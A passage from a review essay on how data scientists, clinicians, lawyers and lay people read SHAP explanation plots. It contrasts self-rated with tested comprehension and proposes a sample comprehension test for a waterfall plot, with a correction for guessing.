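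Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to different ways of working, not to ability. The experts typically read the tutorial, examined one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest, expecting to return to them if necessary. The novices studied each plot closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and remembered the details when answering the questions. This explanation is plausible, but the times in the table complicate it because the two groups spent almost the same share of the session on the plots. They differed more clearly in their time on the tutorial, which would have been about eight minutes for novices and six for experts in a session of average length (68 minutes). Some experts also preferred their own code to SHAP, so an expert's wrong answer does not necessarily mean that they misread a plot.

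The division into experts and novices was not clear-cut either. The researchers set the threshold for experts at 67% on a test of AI literacy, then moved people whose interviews suggested a different level. In the end, 7 of the 11 novices had scored above the threshold, and one expert had scored 45%. Two experts had only five months of job experience, and two novices had more than three years. Because the interviews covered how people usually worked, the grouping itself may have produced some of the differences the study found, such as novices describing their methods in textbook terms.

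In a preliminary study from *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025), 11 people with mathematical or statistical backgrounds classified patients with the help of SHAP plots. Those who used a waterfall plot were the most confident overall but got only 25% right, compared with 41% for the bar chart and 38% for the beeswarm plot. Only three or four people used each plot and the cases varied greatly in difficulty, so this ranking means little. Still, the study is another small example of people with technical training feeling fairly confident while using a plot that wasn't helping them.

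### Caution and over-reliance

The two groups in the *Titanic* study had similar scores but used SHAP very differently. The experts wanted to know the purpose of the task before looking at any plots. They formed hypotheses, asked for more checks on the data and used SHAP mainly to test what they already thought. When a plot disagreed with them, they often dismissed it. Naqvi and colleagues see a risk in this too, because an expert who stops looking at the plots early may keep a wrong first impression.

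Part of the experts' caution came from not understanding SHAP. One expert could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. It isn't, because even in a linear model a SHAP value also depends on how far the passenger is from the average. The expert recognized this gap in their understanding and was unwilling to base decisions on the number. Others complained that the plots were needlessly complicated, though the experts as a group preferred the denser plots and found the bar charts too simplistic or potentially biased.

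The novices based their whole analysis on SHAP. They treated its output as the truth about the model and the passengers, and rarely checked it by other means. One considered the plots more accurate than their own intuition. This reliance had some benefits, since novices went back to the plots before answering and sometimes found things that surprised them, but it also made errors hard to correct. One novice recalled from a plot that men were more likely to survive than women and decided that the passenger on the screen fitted this pattern. Another said the plot showed the opposite. Women survived the sinking at a far higher rate than men, so the first novice had almost certainly read the plot backwards and then found a case that seemed to confirm it.

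### Misreading the plot and failing to question the model

Some errors in these studies came from misreading the plot, such as reversing the effect of sex, mistaking a score for a prediction, or comparing bars drawn to different scales. Clearer labels, fixed scales or a better tutorial might prevent these errors.

Accepting the spike at 38 is usually a different kind of mistake. The participant who said that the explanation "clearly shows it" read the plot correctly but did not ask why one year of age should matter so much, and a lesson in reading SHAP plots would not have fixed that. The same is true of the three labels for federal employees, which only someone who thinks about what the categories mean is likely to notice. It is harder to judge the participants who said nothing about the spike. Some may have seen it and thought it normal, while others may not have seen it, and the count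 of 4 out of 11 does not separate them.

The ten questions in the *Titanic* study have a similar problem. Some were about what a plot showed, and others were about why the model had made a mistake or whether it might be biased. Naqvi and colleagues report only total scores, so a participant who misread two plots gets the same score as one who read every plot correctly but overlooked two faults in the model.

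People can also notice that something is wrong and blame the wrong thing. Several of the *Titanic* experts saw signs that the model was fitted too closely to a few unusual passengers, and distrusted SHAP as a result. Only two recognised that the fault was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. The survey respondents who saw rearranged names made the reverse mistake by doubting a sound model because of a false plot. Both groups were already sceptical, so more scepticism would not have helped them.

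A way to find out where the fault lies would have helped. To check the spike at 38, a data scientist could change the age in one person's record from 37 to 38 and see whether the model's prediction jumps. If it does, the plot describes the model correctly. Counting the people of each age in the data would then show a suspicious number of 38-year-olds, nearly all of the extra ones high earners. For the spike at 78 months, one of Baghele's participants suggested removing the records around that value, fitting the model again and seeing how its behaviour changed.

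## How clinicians, lawyers and other professionals read the plots

Doctors, nurses and lawyers usually know the subject of a model better than the explanation method, while data scientists often know the method better. A cardiologist looking at a SHAP plot for a heart patient knows what each blood test measures and which values are dangerous, but may never have heard of a SHAP value. Most studies have asked such professionals how well they think they understood the plots, and few have tested how well they read them.

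### Finding the longest bar without knowing what it means

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at UK universities. Each read about four fictitious patients who might have cancer of the stomach or oesophagus.

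One of the patients, Joyce, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has indigestion, has lost her appetite and finds it hard to swallow. QCancer estimates her risk at 31.9%. The researchers explained such estimates with two methods, both of which compared the patient with a healthy 40-year-old instead of with an average prediction. The simpler method, occlusion, changes one feature to its healthy value and records how far the risk falls. If Joyce could swallow normally, her risk would drop by 30.8 percentage points, to 1.1%. If she were 40, it would drop by 28.7 points. The six effects in her explanation add up to 108 points, over three times her total risk, because each factor makes the others raise her risk by much more. The values from the other method, SHAP, add up to the gap between the healthy person's risk and Joyce's, but no single bar shows what would happen if she could swallow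 normally.

All participants saw SHAP charts for two patients and occlusion explanations for the other two. Half got the occlusion explanations as charts and half as text. For each patient, participants named the most important feature and rated their understanding of the explanation from 0 to 10. On the next page, they chose the best of four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant. The paper reports the results of that question as odds, which the table converts to percentages.

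| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested understanding** | | |
| Named the top feature for at least three of the four patients | 72% | 86% |
| Chose the right definition, SHAP | about 32% | about 24% |
| Chose the right definition, occlusion | about 24% | about 39% |
| **Self-reported understanding (0 to 10)** | | |
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

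Most participants could find the most important feature, but few knew what its percentage meant. On the definition question, only the medical students' score for occlusion was reliably above the 25% expected from guessing, even though the correct answers closely resembled the text participants had just read beside the explanation.

The SHAP question counted "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature" as a wrong answer, although it is a fair description of a SHAP bar in this case. A healthy 40-year-old's risk of these cancers is close to zero, so SHAP divides up nearly all of the patient's risk. The same answer is clearly wrong for occlusion, whose portions can add up to three times the predicted risk. The occlusion scores are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that medical students may understand such explanations somewhat better than the public does, though most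 of the students still chose a wrong definition.

Both groups reported understanding the occlusion text better than the SHAP chart, by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. The occlusion chart had no significant advantage over the SHAP chart, which suggests that people were responding to the text format more than to the occlusion method. The study had no text version of SHAP because Rago and colleagues could not find a short, faithful way to write one. They also combined the chart and text versions of occlusion when scoring the definition question, so the results do not show whether text improved tested understanding.

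The medical students had an average age of 22 and were not practising doctors. Rago and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPs saw QCancer's estimates with a chart of the features' weights. The chart did not make the GPs trust the algorithm more or follow it more often, and the researchers speculated that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand.

### Three explanations of a patient at risk

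*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed 39 practising nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres but did not test them. The model in the study predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The participants assessed five synthetic patients, all at high risk.

For each patient, participants first ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a rule in random order. The attribution scores came from Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP. After each explanation, participants could change their ranking, and they rated three statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

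| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the explanation" (paraphrased) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Average number of features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Brown and colleagues recommend it as the main type of explanation for clinical systems. But the first three rows are self-reports, and attribution's lead in them is small. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, rules scored 0.82 for understanding and attribution 0.85, and the differences between the three types were no longer significant. Clinicians who started with more trust in machine-learning models also reported understanding the explanations better,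 by about a third of a point for each extra point of trust. They may have understood more, or been readier to agree with favourable statements.

The last row records what participants did, but re-ranking doesn't measure comprehension either. Participants ranked signs that the patient was in danger, so a physician who read the chart perfectly but disagreed with the model had no reason to change the ranking, while a nurse who misread the chart might have changed several places. The attribution charts also showed more features than the other explanations (5.6 on average against 3.8), which gave participants more to reconsider.

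A test might have found misunderstandings that the ratings missed. The researchers standardised the attribution scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero on this scale means an average contribution rather than none, so a feature that raised the risk slightly could have a negative score. This probably mattered little for the largest bars, but we can't tell from the survey whether clinicians knew what zero meant.

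### Cardiologists and a ranking they expected

Interviews can reveal confusion that a rating scale would miss. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. The researchers showed all 15 participants a model's prediction of one patient's risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, based on seven blood measurements. The participants discussed a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and a rule, after a brief introduction to each.

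Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They praised its colours and bars, and several said it gave them a quick overview. But seven showed some confusion about what the SHAP values meant. Several found the axis labels and units unclear, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Six misread the counterfactual table as measurements of the same patient over time.

Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion about the axis. They also note that only a few participants asked in detail about SHAP values, and suggest that clinicians may not need much technical instruction. The small number of questions is weak evidence for this, since someone who thinks they understand a chart has no reason to ask about it. The interviewers did not check afterwards whether participants could say what a bar meant.

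One interview question covered what the explanation showed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, which came close to testing whether participants understood the scope of the plots. Nine participants answered with positive comments about SHAP, although a SHAP plot contains no information about accuracy. Some of them may have meant that a strange-looking plot would make them suspicious, which is reasonable. Others seem to have taken a clear explanation of the prediction as a sign that the prediction was good.

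Ten participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. Its top bar was NT-proBNP, which the heart releases under strain and cardiologists routinely use to assess heart failure. One participant said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Ten participants found the rule, which used only two measurements, too obvious to be useful, and the internist complained, "I already knew that." Both explanations matched what clinicians already believed, but they counted this in favour of the detailed chart and against the short rule. They may therefore have approved of the SHAP chart as much for its detail as for anything they learned from it.

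### Legal experts and a refused loan

Legal experts were less impressed. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine specialists in European data protection law to assess explanations of a bank's credit model. Acting as the bank's legal consultant, the experts considered two customers the model had refused, one of them wrongly. All nine saw a global SHAP plot, and eight also saw local SHAP plots, with one for each of the two possible outcomes. Six experts later gave interviews.

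One expert called the local plots "too difficult for me", and another called them "uninformative". Two described them as "possible cognitively misleading". Others said the plots helped somewhat, and opinion was about evenly divided on whether they were clear enough for an ordinary customer. Several experts wanted plain text instead. One interviewee said of the explanations in general that "it was very unclear what actually was going on in the pictures".

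These are also self-reports, but some complaints show a good grasp of what the plots leave out. Experts objected that the global plot described the model in general and lacked the factors that applied to the individual customer. Many lay participants in other studies overlooked such limits. One expert also doubted that a customer could use the global plot to argue coherently that they were creditworthy.

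Another expert suspected that the global plot was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a current account does not make someone a better borrower. The plot does not show that it would. Like the lay people who misread importance charts, the expert mistook a feature's importance for the effect of changing it. Unlike them, the expert rejected the resulting conclusion, but suspected the plot rather than their own inference.

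The two studies differed in setting and task, so they don't show that cardiologists understand SHAP and lawyers do not. An interviewer introduced each display to the cardiologists and could answer their questions, while the legal experts first saw theirs in an online questionnaire with a short written description. A cardiologist can also find a plot helpful if it draws attention to the right blood test, whereas a lawyer has to decide whether a customer could use it to contest a decision. Most of the legal experts thought the SHAP plots were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair.

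### Ratings in place of tests

Many papers that present a new medical model include a small survey of clinicians, often as evidence that the model's explanations work. These surveys usually measure approval. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, asked five clinicians at one institution to rate SHAP explanations on seven items, from 1 to 5. The highest average (4.60) was for how well SHAP's ranking of the features fitted clinical experience. The two lowest were for how easy the summary plot (3.60) and the waterfall plot (3.80) were to interpret.

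So these clinicians were more confident that the plots were right than that they could read them. Two said the summary plot needed further explanation. An endocrinologist warned that clinicians without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. Algeffari and colleagues call the survey preliminary and recommend formal training before anyone uses the plots in practice.

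Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) conducted another survey for *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, showing 12 practising cardiologists reports on normal and abnormal heartbeats. Each report combined a SHAP plot with a paragraph written by a language model. Eleven cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust in the model, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. For one beat, the paragraph said that a wide QRS complex and an inverted T-wave, two features of the heart's electrical trace, pointed to a premature beat from the lower chambers. A cardiologist could recognise that as sound medicine without looking at the plot. The survey therefore cannot show whether the cardiologists understood the SHAP values or only agreed with the text, which gave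 a diagnosis that went beyond what the SHAP values contain.

The largest group of professionals is the 156 nurses in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A hospital in Taiwan introduced software that drew up their shifts and gave each nurse SHAP explanations. Every nurse had an hour of training in using the system and interpreting SHAP. Over the following six months, the researchers counted how many nurses looked at the explanations and asked the nurses what they thought of them.

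| Measure | Nurses (of 156) |
|---|---|
| Looked at SHAP explanations regularly | 82 |
| Said SHAP helped them understand their shifts | 122 |
| Said SHAP increased their trust | 111 |
| Said SHAP helped them find ways to improve their scheduling priority | 100 |
| Took a test of whether they understood SHAP | 0 |

At least 40 nurses said the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, even though they did not look at the explanations regularly. They may have looked once or twice and learned enough, or they may just have liked having explanations available. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied with the system, but satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look.

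The nurses may also have thought SHAP explained more than it could. SHAP explained only the model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on. A separate optimisation program then assigned the shifts, taking into account staffing rules, other nurses' hours and everyone's preferences. A nurse could have read every bar correctly and still not known why she was working on Saturday night. A bar for recent overtime also does not show what a nurse could do to get better shifts, although 100 nurses believed they had learned this. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that they counted viewing and did not measure comprehension. One manager said that complaints about unfair schedules had fallen because she could show people the SHAP explanation, so it is more important to know whether those people understood it.

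In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patients with four kinds of explanation and rated the global SHAP plot highest, at 4.5 out of 5. They praised it for "immediately showing what matters most", even though a global plot cannot show what mattered most for any of the three patients.

Ratings are more useful for choosing between designs. The clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) preferred plots of whole symptoms with a written summary to standard SHAP bars for individual words. A developer could act on that preference but would still need to test whether the preferred design led to fewer mistakes.

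Such a test can be short. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, gave clinicians a short video about SHAP bar plots and then ten questions before asking for their opinions. Six were multiple choice and included reading an example plot, for instance to find the most important feature for that patient. These questions test the lowest level of comprehension, and the QCancer results show that people can pass at that level without knowing what a bar means. Still, they identify clinicians who cannot read the plot at all, which a trust rating does not. Few of the measures listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) use such questions, and many ask people whether they understood.

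### Does knowing the subject help?

Professional knowledge could make someone a better reader of explanation plots, or it could make reading unnecessary. There is some evidence for both.

The best evidence that professional expertise helps comes from clinicians' comments on the counterfactuals in the heart failure interviews. One counterfactual showed a lower risk for the patient at a sodium level of 155, which a cardiologist said "would be incompatible with life". The same cardiologist pointed out that a colleague might see the suggested rise in haemoglobin and order a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The internist added that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP. A lay reader would not have known enough to spot these problems. Clinicians also noted that the SHAP chart lacked normal ranges, and that a steep rise in a blood value can matter more than its current level.

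Doctors may find the plots easier simply because they already know the words on them. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people reported understanding SHAP charts better when the software added an explanation that related the results to their own background. Doctors reported high understanding with or without it. The paper concludes that their expertise let them interpret SHAP directly, but the doctors were rating their own understanding, and a doctor who recognises every feature may feel comfortable with a chart without knowing what its bars measure. The medical students in the QCancer study reported understanding the SHAP charts slightly better than the public did, but were no better at choosing the correct definition of a SHAP value.

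The argument against relying on professional knowledge is that people may check a plot only against what they already believe. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians found that local explanations increased their trust, particularly when the key features fitted their clinical knowledge. Some also found the charts confusing, especially when they had to work out how several features had combined to produce a diagnosis. A busy clinician may well check only whether the top feature is familiar, because that is much quicker than working out how the features combine.

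Some researchers treat experts' agreement with explanations as proof that the explanations are valid. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory specialists looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a prediction and a SHAP-based explanation, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. On average, they agreed at least somewhat with 96.9% of the explanations. This result helps in judging whether the model relies on sensible features, but it does not show that the specialists understood the explanations. An expert who can classify a cell by eye can agree with "large nucleus" without knowing how SHAP produced it.

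Even researchers can read their expectations into a plot. Algeffari and colleagues interpret a waterfall plot for a patient whose predicted chance of diabetes remission was 24%, against a base value of 38.5%. They write that "persisting hyperglycemia", or high blood sugar, had reduced the chance, and give the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as 5.5%. But they count remission only when HbA1c is below 6.5%, so 5.5% is a good result. High blood sugar would be a sensible reason for a low chance of remission, but this patient did not have it. If the model really did count a good HbA1c against remission, the plot showed something odd that needed investigating, like the spike at age 38 in the census data.

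Explanations can also make experts less likely to challenge a model. Haas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps on their images made more accurate diagnoses overall, but overruled the model's mistakes less often than radiologists without them. They also cite interviews with 11 clinicians that led the researchers to warn that SHAP could create a false sense of understanding and reinforce existing beliefs. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, reports that some fear less experienced colleagues will follow a system's recommendations without judging whether they suit the patient.

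On this evidence, professional knowledge seems to help people judge whether an explanation is plausible more than it helps them read the plot. How much it helps may also depend on the type of explanation. A cardiologist can reject a specific claim, such as a counterfactual with a sodium level of 155, but has much less to object to in a SHAP bar for sodium, since almost any moderate contribution from a relevant blood test looks reasonable.

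The studies of clinicians also made it difficult to see what happens when a plot is implausible. Before their interviews, Haas and colleagues had two experienced cardiologists check that the patient and the explanations made clinical sense. Brown and colleagues had an expert confirm that their five cases were realistic, and they reviewed the explanations themselves. These were sensible precautions for a study of what clinicians prefer, but they removed the plots most likely to show whether clinicians were reading the chart or relying on what they already knew. When NT-proBNP is the longest bar, a cardiologist who names it may have read the chart or answered from experience. If the longest bar were potassium, a cardiologist would have to read the chart to know that.

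## What a comprehension test should measure

A cardiologist who can find the longest bar on a SHAP plot may still not understand the plot well enough to use it. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguished two possible results of an explanation, comprehension ("knowing that" something is the case) and enabledness ("knowing how" to do or decide something). Researchers have not settled which of the two a study should test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* reports that attempts at a common framework have produced no consensus, partly because researchers define the same qualities differently.

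### Five possible targets

Correct reading is the easiest thing to test because questions about ranks, signs and totals have definite answers. Most uses of a plot also depend on it, since someone who reads the bars backwards can only use them well by luck. But people can find the longest bar without knowing what it measures, as most participants in the QCancer study did.

The argument for testing whether readers know the limits of a SHAP plot is that nothing on the plot corrects them when they draw an unsupported conclusion. Most lay people in the earlier studies drew such conclusions, often confidently. But a reader who knows exactly what a plot leaves out can still have no use for the information it shows.

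*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes simulation as a minimal requirement, because explanations that don't help people predict a model in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. In that study, a peak or a valley in a line chart determined the class, and the heatmap showed where to look. Each participant practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 right. Of those 23, 12 could describe the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern. A rule about abstract curves is hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have understood more than they could say. Still, a good simulation score doesn't guarantee that someone can explain the model to a colleague.

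For people who check models, detecting errors matters more than predicting outputs. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests this skill with three image classifiers that give identical answers for the same five images. Participants see an explanation of each answer and choose the classifier they think will be most accurate on new images. Since the answers are the same, participants can judge only by the explanations. However, the researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so the test shows whether people can use such a clue, but not how often real explanations provide one. Someone could also prefer a heatmap that highlights the dog to one that highlights the grass without knowing what either heatmap measures.

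The remaining target is whether explanations improve decisions, for example whether a doctor who sees one treats more patients correctly. Some researchers think this should take priority over the others.

### Explanations as a means to an end

In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that researchers in explainable AI have never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. She describes understanding as an "upstream" outcome. A doctor wants to choose the right treatment, and a refused loan applicant wants to know whether it is worth changing something and reapplying. Hullman says anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it improves and show how people would use it for that task.

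Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a task by the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each combination of action and state. In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one gets the same score in both cases, somewhere between 0 and 1, for example 0.5.

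Suppose half of the patients have a 70% chance of having the disease and the other half a 10% chance. Biopsies for everyone would score 0.4 on average and biopsies for no one 0.5. An ideal physician, who extracts everything relevant from the patients' records, would order biopsies only for the high-risk half and score 0.6. Real physicians might order them for 90% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones, which gives 0.57. If an experiment found that an explanation raised their score to 0.58, Guo and colleagues' three measures would be:

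| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal score minus the best score without information about individual patients | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal score minus the best score possible from knowing only the physicians' unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03 |
| Behavioural value | Physicians' score with the explanation minus their score without it | 0.58 − 0.57 = 0.01 |

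A gain of 0.01 is a third of what was possible, though it looks negligible. If the physicians had started at 0.50, the same gain would have been a tenth. The ideal physician gains nothing from a SHAP plot, because the software calculates the plot from features and a prediction that this physician already uses perfectly. Such explanations can help only people who would otherwise miss something in the features.

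In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) also argue that researchers should test explanations on specific tasks, such as debugging or auditing a model, rather than judge them by whether users find them plausible or satisfying. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, because 88% of the 25 language-model answers they checked by hand matched their own. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

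Explanations have so far done little to improve people's decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of how accurately people classified things, for example as true or false. The table gives the differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Participants | Difference in performance | 95% confidence interval |
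|---|---|---|---|
| AI prediction and explanation, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI prediction and explanation, against the prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The larger effect includes the benefit of the AI's prediction, so it doesn't show that explanations help. The second row isolates the effect of the explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a typical participant with explanations does better than about 54% of those who see only the predictions. Even this may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

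Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output from the meta-analysis, so it does not show whether explanations help people understand models. It also measures only accuracy, though an explanation might save time or help people learn.

### Why a decision score is not enough

If an explanation doesn't improve decisions, people may have misread it, read it correctly but ignored it, or already known everything useful in it. The decision score is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer labels might help someone who reads a bar backwards, but they won't help someone who already knew what the bar shows.

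Guo and colleagues' benchmarks can identify some tasks where explanations can add little. When they re-analysed two earlier studies, they found that explanations hardly changed people's accuracy at judging whether product reviews were positive or negative. People's own judgements already reflected most of the useful information in the explanations, so the small effect isn't a sign of poor comprehension. But the benchmarks can't show whether a particular person misread a bar in a plot.

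Decisions can also improve without any understanding of the model. In the other study that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting words at random raised it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about how the model works, so comprehension can't explain that gain.

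*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) described a process in which instruction and explanations give people a mental model of the AI system, and a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and good performance. A study that measures only performance can't show which step failed.

Some people also have a right to an explanation even if it makes their decisions worse by the researcher's measure. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against a physics degree because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation, even though that makes regret more likely. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the score omits something people value. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise accept that understanding a model may be a goal in itself.

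Every study of explanation plots should therefore test reading and scope, along with whatever matters for the plot's intended use. That might be error detection for data scientists, and would usually be decisions for doctors.

### Asking people whether they understood

Asking people to rate their own understanding is easier than testing it, but the two can give different results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations had positive effects on self-reported understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding.

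The more recent heatmap experiment shows how much they can differ. In some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it covered only part of the peak or valley.

| Overlap between the highlighted area and the peak or valley | Correct predictions (guessing: 50%) | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

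Almost two fifths of the people shown the worst explanations thought they understood the AI, although as a group they predicted it hardly better than a coin toss. Participants also gave four other ratings, such as how complete the explanation seemed. Individual ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group shown fully correct explanations, but the correlations were mostly close to zero in the other groups.

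Some of that drop is unavoidable. If everyone had guessed on all 20 charts, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The standard deviation was about 13 points in the two groups with the worst explanations, so most of the differences between people there were due to luck, which no rating could have predicted. The group with 85% overlap is better evidence against self-reports, because its scores varied much more (18 points) and most of the ratings still had almost no relationship with them.

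Collaris and colleagues found a more encouraging link between informativeness ratings and correct answers. Overall, participants scored about 6 percentage points lower with the force plot than with the bar chart, and the force plot's lower informativeness ratings accounted for a quarter of that gap. However, participants rated each plot after answering the questions about it, so they may have called a plot informative because they found the questions easy. One of the rating statements was that the plot provided enough information to answer the questions. People who wrongly thought that the plot showed what happens when a feature increases had an extra reason to agree.

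Self-reports measure how people feel about a plot, which affects whether they will use it. Low ratings can show that a plot is tiring or off-putting even if people eventually get the answers right. Ratings are also needed to measure overconfidence, which matters because a wrong answer does more harm when the person is sure of it. A confidence rating after each question measures this better than one overall rating, because people can be justifiably confident about the ranks but overconfident about the scope.

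### Six questions about one waterfall plot

A SHAP waterfall plot provides enough material for a short test. Suppose that the base value is 200 thousand, the model predicts 220 thousand for one house, and the plot has these bars from top to bottom:

| Feature | Bar (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Distance to the station: 8 km | −40 |
| Size: 110 square metres | +35 |
| Last digit of the listing number: 7 | +20 |
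| Age: 60 years | +10 |
| Garden: yes | −5 |

The bars for age and garden point the opposite way from what most people would expect, so participants who answer from general knowledge will give different answers from those who read the plot.

| Skill | Question | Correct answer | What wrong answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which feature contributed most, whether up or down? | Distance | "Size": thinks that only increases count as important |
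| Sign | Did the garden raise or lower the prediction, compared with the base value? | Lowered it | "Raised it": used general knowledge or mixed up the colours |
| Total | (With the final figure covered) What price does the model predict? | 220 | "200": gave the base value. "260": gave the rightmost point that the bars reach. "310": added all the bars as if they were positive |
| Scope | According to this plot alone, what would the model predict if the house were 70 years old? | Cannot infer | "More": read the +10 bar as a trend. "Less": used general knowledge |
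| Simulation | (After studying plots of other houses) What would the model predict if this house were 2 km from the station? | 245 | "290": replaced the −40 bar with a +30 bar from another house. "330": gave the likely sale price, not the model's prediction |
| Planted error | Should someone check anything here before using the model? What, and why? | The listing number, because its last digit has nothing to do with a house's value | "No": accepted the bar because it was on the chart |

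The total question covers all the bars to avoid the problem with partial sums in Collaris and colleagues' questions.

The simulation question needs other plots because this one doesn't contain the answer. The researcher gets the correct answer by running the model on the altered house. To make the question fair, the practice plots should include two houses that differ only in their distance from the station, with predictions about 25 thousand apart. A full test would have many such questions. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) created its test cases by changing one to three features at random, and balanced changes that altered the prediction against changes that didn't. Without that balance, participants could do well by always answering "no change".

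Every multiple-choice question should include "Cannot infer" as an option, because including it only in the scope question would give away the answer. Some plots should have no planted error, to identify participants who are suspicious of everything. The researcher needs to decide in advance how to score people who name the garden's negative bar instead of the listing number, since the negative bar is odd but could be right. It also helps to have two people score written answers independently. In the heatmap study, two coders initially agreed on 173 of 200 descriptions of the rule and settled the rest by discussion.

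A test with a single plot can't catch every misreading. To catch the error Jalali and colleagues found with changing scales, a test needs two plots in which bars of equal length stand for different amounts.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, some people choose the right answer by luck. Suppose that a share *k* of participants know the answer and the rest guess, with a probability *c* of being right. The overall score *s* is then

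$$s=k+(1-k)c$$

and solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

$$k=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

In the study by Xuan, Small and colleagues, 39% of participants recognised that a counterfactual left a question open. Participants chose from three options, so *c* is 1/3 and *k* is (0.39 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 9%.

This result depends on the assumption that everyone who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random. For the feature importance chart in the same study, the score was about 20%, which gives a *k* of −20%. The share of people who know the answer can't be negative, so the assumption must be wrong. Most participants had a reason to choose a wrong answer. Random guessing also can't explain why 91% of Collaris and colleagues' participants inferred a rise or a fall from the plot, because only 50% would have done so by guessing.

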